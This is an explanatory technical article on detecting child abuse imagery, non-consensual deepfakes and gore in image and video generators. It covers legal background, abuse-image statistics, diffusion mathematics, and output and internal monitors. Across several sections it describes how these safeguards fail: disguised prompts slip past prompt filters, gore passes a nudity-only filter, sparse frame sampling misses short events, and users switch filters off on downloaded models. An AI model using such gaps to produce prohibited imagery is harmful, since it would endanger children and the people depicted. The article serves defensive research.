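# Monitoring image and video generators from the inside for prohibited content

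## What must a generator be kept from making, and where can it be watched?

Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a written description, sometimes together with a photograph, into a new image or video. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until an image or video remains. Generators can produce child sexual abuse imagery, sexual images of real people who did not consent to them, and graphic violence. Companies that run generators mostly guard against this with prompt filters, which check the user's text before generation starts, and output filters, which check the finished image or video before anyone sees it. In the past few years, researchers have also tested internal monitors, which are detectors that examine the model's intermediate results during generation and can stop the run early.

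### Three kinds of prohibited content

Criminal law prohibits child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation whose analysts have legal permission to view such material so that they can get it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) defines AI-generated CSAM as images or video depicting the sexual abuse of children, made partly or wholly with generative AI. In the UK this material is illegal regardless of how realistic it looks. US federal law is less uniform. According to the IWF's summary from early 2026, prosecutors can use the child abuse statutes when a picture shows a real child and obscenity law when the whole picture is synthetic, and one district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession. British law now also covers image generators made to produce CSAM. The government's *Crime and Policing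 Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new offence of adapting, possessing or supplying one, with a maximum sentence of five years.

A non-consensual deepfake is a synthetic image or video, here usually sexual, of a real person who did not consent to it. The same picture of a consenting adult, or of someone who does not exist, may be legal, and the image itself does not show whether the person exists or consented. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban also covers systems that generate CSAM, and fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

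The ban covers apps that advertise undressing people, as well as providers whose systems yield such material as a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers therefore need adequate technical safeguards before they enter the EU market. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. For a company with a general-purpose image model, legal compliance now depends partly on how well its detector works.

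Violent imagery is usually legal, and it is common in war photography and horror films. A provider that bars gore does so in its own terms of use and decides for itself what counts. Researchers who need a definition have to establish one by asking people. In 2025 Pang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, showed 403 recruited viewers 2,112 generated clips that the researchers had provisionally classed as unsafe. Fewer than half, 937, were consistently judged unsafe. Of those, 204 were categorised as "Violent/Bloody" and 579 as "Terrifying", with some clips in both categories. Any detector trained on such labels will be uncertain in the same way. A single classifier rarely works for all three kinds of content, partly because age, consent and context are different things to recognise.

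### What the abuse-image counts measure

The most widely quoted figures on scale come from the IWF, whose analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of CSAM in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The headline's 40% compares six months with twelve. The monthly average rose from about 376 to about 1,050, which is 2.8 times as many.

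Those figures cover only still images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its combined total of 8,029 images and videos implies 4,586 images for 2025, rather than 4,512. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* also gives 4,586. The difference of 74 is too small to change the trend.

These numbers count material that analysts found and judged both realistic and criminal. They give a minimum for production but little indication of its true size, because nobody can count the files on private computers. Some of the increase could come from more searching or more public reports. The figures also don't measure how many children are depicted, since the same child may appear many times and some creators make large sets depicting one child.

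The IWF says its experts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never took place. Some AI-generated images have presumably been counted as photographs, so the official share of AI images in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded, is probably a little low.

The counts have a more basic limitation as evidence about detectors, which is that they do not show which generator made an image or whether any filter was in place. An image made on a home computer with a modified model is not evidence about a commercial service's filters. The counts establish that the problem is large and growing, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for any safeguard.

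In the first half of 2026, the IWF's Report Remove service received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These include ordinary photo editing, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The figure often appears beside the image totals, but it counts reports of suspected fakes and should not be added to them.

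### One picture, from prompt to pixels

Following one image through Stable Diffusion v1.5 helps show where a detector could intervene. The model is old and small by current standards, but anyone can download it, much of the research on internal monitoring uses it, and its main stages recur in its successors.

Training fixes what the network can do. An encoder first compresses a real picture into a latent, the compact numerical form in which most generators work. In Stable Diffusion v1.5 a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers to store, becomes a latent of 16,384. Call this clean latent z₀. The training program then mixes noise into it:

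zₜ = √(ᾱₜ) · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The symbols mean the following:

- t is the noise level, a whole number from 1 to T, where T is typically 1,000.
- zₜ is the latent after noising to level t.
- ε is a fresh draw of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, in the same shape as the latent.
- ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original remains. The designers choose a small amount of noise βₛ for each level s, and ᾱₜ is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ). It starts near 1 and falls towards 0.

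At ᾱₜ = 0.01, for instance, zₜ is 0.1 times the clean latent plus about 0.995 times the noise ε. The network receives zₜ, the level t and the picture's caption, and outputs an estimate of ε. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and ε.

Generation runs the other way. The user types a prompt, and a text encoder, which is a separate network, converts it into a block of numbers, c. The program draws a latent of pure noise, z_T. The main network takes in that latent, the noise level and c, and returns its noise estimate, written ε̂ₜ. Now the formula above can be solved for z₀, with the estimate standing in for the true noise:

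ẑ₀(t) = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂ₜ) / √(ᾱₜ)

The predicted clean latent is the model's estimate at step t of the finished latent. It exists at every step, including the first, and it matters for monitoring because a decoder can turn it into a viewable preview.

The generator doesn't stop at the first estimate and show it to the user because that estimate is bad. The error in ẑ₀ is the error in the noise estimate multiplied by √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ), a factor of about 10 at ᾱₜ = 0.01, 1 at 0.5, and one third at 0.9. Early previews are blurry, and detail arrives late. How early a usable outline appears also varies between models. Pang and colleagues attribute good early detection in the video generator MagicTime to rough outlines that are present almost from the start, and poorer early detection in another, VideoCrafter, to their absence.

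So the program takes a small step in place of a leap. It combines the predicted clean latent with slightly less noise than before:

zₜ₋₁ = √(ᾱₜ₋₁) · ẑ₀(t) + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂ₜ

Then the network runs again on the result. This rule comes from a sampling method called DDIM, in the version that adds no new randomness. DDIM can also skip most of the noise levels, in which case t − 1 means the next level on a shorter list. Fifty denoising steps, the usual number in research tests, give nearly the quality of a thousand.

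One refinement affects every step. Pictures made as just described tend to follow the prompt only loosely, so most systems apply classifier-free guidance. The network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the program amplifies the difference:

ε̂ₜ = ε(∅) + w · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

Here ε(c) is the noise estimate with the prompt, ε(∅) is the estimate without it, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted estimate; Stable Diffusion users commonly set w to around 7.5. The guided estimate then goes into both of the preceding formulas. Guidance roughly doubles the computation. The difference in the brackets isolates the prompt's contribution at that step, and a detector can read that too.

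After the last step, a decoder expands the finished latent into pixels. Video generators work the same way, but their latent also extends over time. Many newer models train the network to output a "velocity", the direction from clean latent to noise, instead of the noise. A predicted clean latent can still be computed at each step, though with different algebra.

### Where a detector can take its reading

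The prompt is the earliest place to check and requires the least compute. A filter there uses very little compared with generating a picture, and refusing the prompt avoids the whole run. However, the same prompt can produce an acceptable picture from one random latent and an unacceptable one from another, and a prompt filter has to give both the same verdict. Users can also word a request so that the filter misses its meaning. When the user also supplies a photograph, the provider can inspect it before starting, which matters for tools that edit pictures of real people.

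A detector can instead read the text encoding, c, which is closer than the typed words to what the generator will act on. The encoding is still computed before the random latent enters, so a detector reading it, like one reading the typed words, can't detect differences between one run and the next. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, add that text encodings remain sensitive to changes in surface wording.

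Once denoising begins, the prompt and the random latent act together, and a detector can use three kinds of internal data. The first is the network's activations, the numbers computed in its inner layers. The second is the predicted noise, which Yang and colleagues feed to a small classifier at step 5 of a 50-step run. The third is the unfinished latent, usually converted into ẑ₀, an estimate of the finished latent. Pang and colleagues train a separate classifier on this estimate for each of the 50 steps and combine their votes. Stopping a 50-step run after step 5 skips 90% of the denoising and all of the final decoding.

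With DDIM in its non-random form, the weights, settings, prompt and first latent together determine the finished picture before denoising begins, but it takes the denoising computation to work out what that picture is. An internal monitor assumes that a narrow question, such as whether the picture will contain prohibited content, can be roughly answered well before the picture is complete.

The finished output is the last place to check for prohibited content, and the only one where a detector can examine what the user would actually receive. An output filter can run on any picture, whatever made it, but by then the provider has spent the compute for the whole generation. That waste is modest for a still image. Pang and colleagues estimate that a video takes tens of times longer to generate than an image, so there is more reason to stop a video early.

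Pang and colleagues sort defences by the access they need, a division that is useful well beyond video. "Model-free" methods, such as prompt filters and output filters, leave the generator alone, and a company can buy them from someone else. "Model-read" methods monitor the generator's internals and change nothing, except that they can end a run. "Model-write" methods change the model or the way it generates. Concept erasure, for example, alters the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Safe Latent Diffusion, an older technique, keeps the weights but steers the denoising away from unwanted themes. It still counts as "model-write" because it changes the picture.

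These categories overlap somewhat. A detector on the text encoding needs access to only one component of the generator. Methods can also be combined. For example, an internal monitor could trigger steering instead of a refusal. Modifying a model may degrade harmless pictures and often requires further training. Monitoring doesn't alter the pictures it allows through, but whoever wants the monitor must control the computer running the model. Pang and colleagues assume that the provider can inspect every intermediate value and that the malicious user gets only the output. That assumption doesn't hold for copies of a model that people download.

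### How to score a detector

Comparisons between these methods use a few measures, all calculated from one table of counts. In a made-up example, a detector examines 1,000 images, of which 100 are prohibited.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of prohibited items that the detector catches (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Some papers instead report the true-negative rate, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited (90 of 135, or about 67%). The base rate is the share of all items that are prohibited, here 10%. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from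 one row of the table, so they do not depend on the base rate, but precision drops as prohibited items become rarer.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94.5% here, but a detector that never flags anything would score 90%. Pang and colleagues avoid this high baseline by testing on equal numbers of harmless and unsafe videos, where the same detector would score only 50%. High accuracy on such a test is meaningful, but precision calculated from it would not carry over to a public service where few requests are prohibited.

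Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC or AUROC) summarises how well the scores separate prohibited items from permitted ones. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen prohibited item scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

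A detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly in use. When Yang and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on undisguised prompts, it reached an AUC of 0.89 but an accuracy of only 57.5%. The scores ranked the prompts fairly well, but the threshold was wrong for that test. AUC also averages over thresholds that no provider would choose, such as those that block half of all harmless requests. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the false-positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%, which is the share of harmless requests a provider would block in order to catch 95% of prohibited ones.

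## How do filters on finished images and videos work?

Hash matching checks finished files for copies of images that analysts have already identified as illegal. Classifiers evaluate images that nobody has reviewed, which include almost everything a generator makes.

### Matching known files

A hash function turns a file into a short string, called a hash, that works as a fingerprint. The filter computes the hash of each new file and looks for it in a database of hashes from known abuse images. Because the database holds only hashes, a company can search for illegal images without possessing any.

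*Perceptual hashing technology*, by the UK online safety regulator Ofcom, distinguishes hashes for exact matches from hashes for near matches. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact duplicates. A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, and similar-looking pictures get similar hashes, so it also finds resized or compressed copies. PhotoDNA is the perceptual hash best known for finding CSAM, and Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* lists PDQ and pHash as others. PDQ reduces a picture to a 256-bit hash, and two pictures match if their hashes differ in few enough bits.

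Hash matching doesn't help with a picture that a generator has just made. New material "by definition, won't match any existing hash", according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) from ROOST, which develops free moderation software. Accepting looser matches doesn't solve the problem, because a perceptual hash records a picture's rough visual pattern, not its meaning. Two generated images of the same prohibited scene can have hashes as far apart as those of two unrelated photographs.

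Hash matching can still check photographs that users upload for editing and recognise a generated image that is already circulating, once an analyst has added it to the database. For new images, providers need a classifier that estimates whether the content is prohibited. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods as a pair. OpenAI released such a classifier for CSAM in November 2026.

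### Measuring distance from a list of concepts

An early filter for generated images came with Stable Diffusion in 2022. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training pushes a picture and its caption towards similar embeddings, so a picture of a dog ends up near the word "dog". The filter measures how near a finished picture lies to each of 17 fixed concepts:

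cos(e, cᵢ) = (e · cᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

Here e is the picture's embedding and cᵢ is the embedding of concept i. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each concept has its own threshold τᵢ, and the filter blacks out the picture if

cos(e, cᵢ) > τᵢ − δ for any i.

The adjustment δ is normally zero. When the picture is also close to one of three "special care" concepts, δ becomes positive, which makes the filter stricter.

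The developers published the concepts only as numbers. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out which words the numbers represented and found that all 17 concerned sex or nudity. The three special-care concepts were depictions of children. The filter let through gore, including violent pictures of children, because none of the 17 concepts covered violence and the special-care rule only lowers the thresholds for the sexual concepts.

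The embedding also produced some odd false alarms. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Without anyone intending it, CLIP placed pictures of Trump near one of the sexual concepts.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three filters with human verdicts on 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion checker did worst, matching the human verdict on 59.0% of them. A classifier from an earlier study of unsafe generated images matched it on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%.

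### Training a classifier on examples

Developers can also train a classifier on thousands of labelled pictures instead of naming concepts. Many of these classifiers, including the open-source NSFW_Detector, use CLIP's image network unchanged and add a small final layer trained on its embeddings. NudeNet, another nudity detector, is a whole network trained from scratch. Q16, which covers violence and several other categories but not sexual content, learns two artificial text embeddings, one for acceptable pictures and one for objectionable ones, and checks which of them a new picture is closer to.

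Each classifier can detect only the kinds of content shown in its training pictures. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) found that a trained image classifier did well on pornography and less well on other kinds of risk. For this reason, researchers often run Q16 and NudeNet together and block a picture if either flags it.

Training data also matters because most of the older classifiers learned from real-world images, which differ from generated ones in style, noise and layout. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *UnsafeBench*, using about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three annotators labelled them under 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

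| Filter | Category | Real-world images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | Sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |

Most filters lost between 0.04 and 0.11. MultiHeaded, the only small classifier trained on generated images, improved. This suggests that the losses come from a mismatch with the training data rather than from generated images being inherently harder to judge.

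The misclassified pictures suggested two possible causes of the mismatch. Many showed nudity or violence in a painterly style, and others were grids of several small images. Qu and colleagues tested both by making 153 versions of 17 unsafe real-world images that the classifiers had caught, restyling some as oil paintings and tiling others into grids. The classifiers' success rate generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but the experiment tests the cause directly, which comparing two image collections cannot do.

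The differences between the scores are more reliable than the absolute scores. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the apparent errors are disagreements about the labels. The pictures also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer generators may produce a different mismatch.

### Judging a picture against a written policy

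A classifier with fixed categories needs retraining whenever the rules change. A provider can avoid this by using a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. The provider writes the rule in ordinary language and asks the model whether a picture breaks it.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, built a small model for this purpose, with 3 billion parameters. Its input has three parts: an instruction that says how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the picture. The model doesn't write an explanation. The filter takes the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" and converts them into a single number:

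s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A result of 0.5 or more counts as a violation, unless the provider chooses another threshold. The training data often paired the same picture with one question about the category it violated and another about a neighbouring category it didn't. This taught the model to check for the specific category in the question, whereas an ordinary classifier might react to anything unpleasant. The model's average F1 on three image benchmarks was 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next-best model.

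A real policy has many rules, so one question is rarely enough. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used this model to apply the social network Bluesky's policy, asking ten separate questions, one per type of harm, and supplying the full policy each time. A post passed if all ten scores fell below 0.5. Otherwise, it received the label with the highest score.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) lists three problems with having a model check images against written rules: subjective wording, long and complicated rulebooks, and biases in the models themselves. It proposes rewriting each rule in objective terms and breaking it into simple preconditions that the model can check, using longer reasoning only when a quick answer is unclear.

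*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on images whose danger lies in their use, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. The test set had 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Five dedicated safety models caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful images when they received only the picture. One of them, Llama Guard 4, rose from 14.6% to 43.0% when it also received the user's prompt. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, caught 62.6% with a general policy and 90.8% when the researchers split the decision into separate conditions. It raised no false alarms on the 200 harmless images, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

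Providers are most concerned about three other kinds of content. The prompt result applies to those too, because the facts that make a picture prohibited, such as a lack of consent, are often not visible in it.

### How much do current filters catch?

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the most useful recent test of filters for sexual and violent imagery. The researchers generated images with five downloadable models, some from ordinary news captions and some from prompts for five kinds of harmful content. Eight people rated a balanced sample of 1,500 images, with at least four ratings per image. The researchers then compared those ratings with the verdicts of three filters, all using a threshold of 0.5: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma.

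The false-positive rates in this table are calculated from the paper's precision and recall and the number of images that people labelled as harmful, about 183 for sexual content and 517 for violence.

| Filter | Sexual: recall | Sexual: false-positive rate | Violence: recall | Violence: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30.4% | 0.1% | 68.6% | 3% |
| Rekognition | 70.7% | 5% | 63.4% | 2% |
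| ShieldGemma | 20.1% | 25% | 37.2% | 13% |

OpenAI's service missed more than two thirds of the 183 sexual images, partly because the benchmark counts "mild" content as harmful and about 56 of the images were only mild. But the service also missed most of the moderate and extreme images. It caught about 55 images in total, which would be only 43% of the moderate and extreme ones even if none of the 55 was mild.

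The threshold is a better explanation, because the same service has an AUC of 0.92 for sexual content. A provider could catch many more images by lowering the threshold. That wouldn't help with ShieldGemma, whose AUC for sexual content is 0.50, no better than chance. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected images that participants had identified as harmful. ShieldGemma 2 classified 55.5% of them as safe and, consistent with that result, performed worst on sexual ones.

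The false-positive rates are probably higher than a provider would see in ordinary use, because most of the harmless images in the sample came from prompts that asked for something harmful. When the prompts were plain news captions, OpenAI's service flagged at most 0.2% of any generator's images as sexual and at most 0.8% as violent. Rekognition flagged between 1.4% and 2.3% as violent.

Neither this benchmark nor *UnsafeBench* covers CSAM, because researchers cannot lawfully collect it for an open test. A filter's accuracy on adult nudity is a poor guide to its accuracy on CSAM.

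### Filtering video

Most video filters are image filters that run many times. The filter takes some frames from the clip, scores each one separately and combines the scores, usually by keeping the highest:

b(V) = max s(fₜ), over the sampled frames t

If b(V) exceeds the threshold, the filter blocks the whole clip. Nvidia's video generator Cosmos comes with a filter of this type, which scores every frame and rejects the video if any frame is unsafe (*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, 2025). Other filters check only some of the frames to save computation. *SafeLens* (2026), a video filter that uses a vision-language model, samples between 2 and 20 frames per video, at most one per second.

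Sparse sampling can miss short events. If a filter samples k of a clip's N frames at even intervals, and the prohibited content lasts d frames, the chance of catching it is at most kd/N. With 8 samples from 97 frames, the chance of sampling any part of a five-frame event is at most 41%. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives sparse sampling as one of three reasons why models that summarise videos leave out harmful content. The others are loss of detail within each frame and weak use of the visual information when the model writes its answer. Because those models were writing summaries, their omission rates do not apply to a filter that answers a direct question.

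Checking more frames takes more compute and gives the filter more chances to be wrong. If each frame had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an 81-frame clip would have a nearly 8% chance of at least one. The actual increase is smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors tend to coincide.

Even a filter that scores every frame can miss harm that appears only in the order of the frames, because the highest score is the same in any order. For example, a person near a railing and a person on the ground may each look harmless in a still, while the clip shows a push.

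In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They generated clips using prompts from an existing benchmark for harmful actions that unfold in stages, and their filter checked 8 of the 97 frames in each clip. In 12.5% of these clips, the filter found nothing wrong but a model that examined the frames in order judged the clip harmful. That figure is uncertain because they set the filter's threshold on only 30 harmless clips. Scoring all 97 frames would have caught 35 of the 107 clips that the filter missed in the whole experiment. In the other 72, no single frame looked unsafe.

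People largely agreed with the model's judgement. In a study, 110 participants said they would block 70.6% of these clips when they watched them normally, 16.0% when the frames were shuffled, and 5.0% of harmless comparison clips. The drop after shuffling shows that most of the harm in these clips comes from the order of the frames. The 70.6% is not a miss rate for video in general, because the researchers chose clips that the filter had passed.

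A filter can avoid the problem by giving a vision-language model several consecutive frames at once. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared this with frame-by-frame checks on a generator that releases video in short chunks as it makes them. Each clip had 81 frames and lasted about five seconds. The study measured the average number of harmful frames a viewer would see before the filter stopped the clip, across 374 unsafe requests, and the share of 225 harmless clips that the filter interrupted.

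| Output filter | Harmful frames shown | Harmless clips interrupted | Filter time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 s |
| Image classifiers, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 2.24 s |
| Image classifiers, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 1.3% | 4.55 s |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 1.85 s |

Checking eight times as many frames helped only a little, while switching to a video model removed most of the remaining harm and took less time. The comparison somewhat favours the video model, since the same model helped produce the labels. However, human labels on 70 complete clips gave similar results, with 1.2 harmful frames shown under the video model against 48.6 with no filter. Harmful sequences of actions remained the hardest category for every detector.

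Sound gets much less attention. A filter that examines only frames will miss a threat or sexual speech on the soundtrack. The usual addition is a transcript, which captures words but loses tone of voice, screams and other sounds that aren't speech. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a study of advertising videos, adapted several models to video by giving them evenly spaced frames and text from speech recognition.

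### What checking last gains and costs

Judging the finished picture matters because requests and results often differ. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues requested images with sexual prompts, people found sexual content in only 47.6% of them. People also found sexual content in 7.6% of the images from prompts for gore. Even harmless requests can produce harmful results. Cao, Ding and colleagues detected harm in 23.8% of clips from plainly harmless requests on risky subjects, compared with 2.7% for ordinary harmless requests.

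One output filter can also serve several generators, and the provider can retrain it or rewrite its policy without changing the generators. Its accuracy may still differ among them, as the results for painterly images suggest.

The wasted computation matters more when the filter blocks requests more often. In the video test, generating a clip took 13.1 seconds, several times as long as any of the checks. If the filter blocks one request in a thousand, it wastes about 0.1% of the computation the provider uses for generation, but this share grows if users keep repeating blocked requests. When video is streamed, viewers have also already seen the earlier chunks by the time the filter reacts.

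Because the filter runs after the image is finished, the prohibited image also exists, at least briefly, on the provider's computer. This hardly matters for gore, but for CSAM it means the provider's system has produced a complete illegal image, and a log or cache could keep a copy after the filter blocks it.

An output filter is a separate program that runs after the generator, so it works only if someone runs it. A company can enforce this on its own servers, but users who download a model decide for themselves whether to run the filter. Giakoumoglou and colleagues, for example, ran all five of their generators with the external filters switched off.

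## How can an image generator's internal state reveal what it is about to produce?

If two runs start from the same random latent but use different prompts, the network's noise estimates differ as early as the first denoising step, and only the prompts can explain the difference. These estimates determine the final picture, so they must contain some information about it.

### Why different wordings converge

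A disguised prompt gets past a prompt filter because its wording, and often its text encoding, is far from that of a plain request for the same thing. But the disguise is only useful if the generator still produces the prohibited picture, and to do that, the network has to push the latent in roughly the same direction as it would for a plain request. Once denoising begins, the network's internal states for the two prompts should therefore be more alike than the prompts themselves.

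Yang and colleagues checked this on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with plain sexual prompts and disguised versions of them. They plotted the text encodings on a two-dimensional map that places similar items close together, and the plain and disguised prompts formed separate clusters. The two groups overlapped on a map of the network's predicted noise.

Maps of this kind can exaggerate or hide gaps, so the accuracy of the detector, In-Generation Detection (IGD), is better evidence. IGD was trained only on plain unsafe prompts and harmless captions. In a test with equal numbers of sexual prompts and harmless captions, it was right 94.3% of the time when the sexual prompts were plain. Disguising the prompts made almost no difference, with accuracy between 93.0% and 94.8% across five sets of disguised prompts.

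One weakness of this result is that the classifier may partly have learned to recognise everyday photographs. The harmless captions came from COCO, a collection of such photographs with short descriptions, while the unsafe prompts came from I2P, a collection of prompts for image generators. Yang and colleagues also tested the classifier on 500 toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan, which earlier researchers had chosen because their sentences resemble COCO captions. The AUC was 0.948, compared with 0.955 on I2P, so sentence form does not explain the result, though COCO's subject matter might still explain some of it.

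Some of an image's content can be fixed in the first denoising step. This matters because convergence would be of little use if it happened only near the end of the run. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) ran the first step with a prompt describing a person covered in blood, and every later step with a prompt about a dog on the grass. The finished picture still contained blood, even though the latent still looked like random noise after the first step. This is a single example, so it can't establish how often this happens.

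### Reading the noise estimate

IGD flattens the noise predicted at step 5 of 50 into one long list of numbers and passes it to a classifier with five fully connected layers. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,400 unsafe prompts, 200 from each of seven categories, and 1,400 harmless captions. The generator already predicts the noise to make the image, so the classifier is the only extra computation.

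The noise estimate shows whether a request is unsafe more clearly than it shows what kind of unsafe content the request involves. When Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose between the seven unsafe categories and "harmless", it recognised 94.0% of the harmless prompts, but its best result for an unsafe category was 67.2%, for "shocking". Guessing would give 12.5%, so the estimate contains some information about the category, but a provider with different rules for gore and nudity would need something more precise.

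A three-layer classifier ranked prompts slightly better than the five-layer version, with an AUC of 0.965, but its accuracy was only 50.2% because its threshold was badly placed. The information in the noise estimate is apparently simple enough for a small classifier to use.

### Matching picture regions to forbidden words

Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses a U-Net, which shrinks the latent through a series of blocks, processes it at low resolution in a middle block, and expands it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, where each region of the picture has a query vector and each word has a key vector. The network compares these vectors to determine how strongly each word influences each region.

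Wukong, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, reuses this trained matching system. It swaps the roles, so that words for prohibited content supply the queries and picture regions supply the keys:

Q = W_key · E

K = W_query · φ

V = W_new · φ

F = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

The symbols mean the following:

- E holds the text encodings of seven category words, such as "sexual" and "violence".
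- φ holds the U-Net's features just before its last cross-attention layer, with one vector for each region.
- W_key and W_query are the U-Net's own weights, which stay fixed.
- W_new is a new set of weights, which the researchers train.
- d is the length of the query and key vectors.

The softmax turns each category's scores into weights over the regions that add up to 1. F therefore has one row per category, and each row mixes information from the regions that best match that category. A few more trained layers convert each row into a probability. The U-Net already matches words to regions, so the detector only has to learn how to turn those matches into probabilities.

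Liu and colleagues run their detector on features from an early step and stop generation if it finds prohibited content. Their attention maps suggest why this can work. When the model was generating a naked woman, the regions where she would appear matched the word "sexual" more strongly than their surroundings did, typically within the first ten steps.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Detect-and-Guide, a 2025 method that uses cross-attention maps to identify harmful concepts in the noisy latent. The maps are for artificial words, called guideline tokens, that the method's developers optimise. When the method finds a harmful concept, it steers the denoising away from that concept and lets the run continue.

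### Attention heads in diffusion transformers

Many newer generators, including FLUX and Qwen-Image, replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which puts the words and picture regions into one sequence and lets every item attend to every other. It has no separate cross-attention layer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Concepts Lie Within?* that many safety techniques for U-Nets therefore don't carry over. However, the part of the joint attention table that links picture regions to words does the same job as cross-attention.

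Zhang and colleagues studied these links in FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 blocks with 24 attention heads each, or 1,368 heads in total. Each head computes its own attention table. They define the sensitivity of head k to a word w as

Sₖ(w) = the mean of the largest 5% of attention weights from picture regions to w in head k.

They use the largest 5% because a concept usually occupies only part of the picture. The 1,368 sensitivities make up the word's attention head vector, v(w).

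Only a few heads matter for any one concept. Across 1,500 prompts about everyday objects, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of total sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues also tested causation on a picture whose prompt contained the word "nude". Cutting the link to that word in the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity, while cutting it in the least sensitive 99% left the picture unsafe.

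The vectors also identify concepts well. Matching each vector to its nearest neighbour gave the right object 98.7% of the time, out of 100 possible objects. This allows a detector that needs no training, only a library of reference vectors:

r(w) = maxᵢ [cos(v(w), riskᵢ) − maxⱼ cos(v(w), safeⱼ)]

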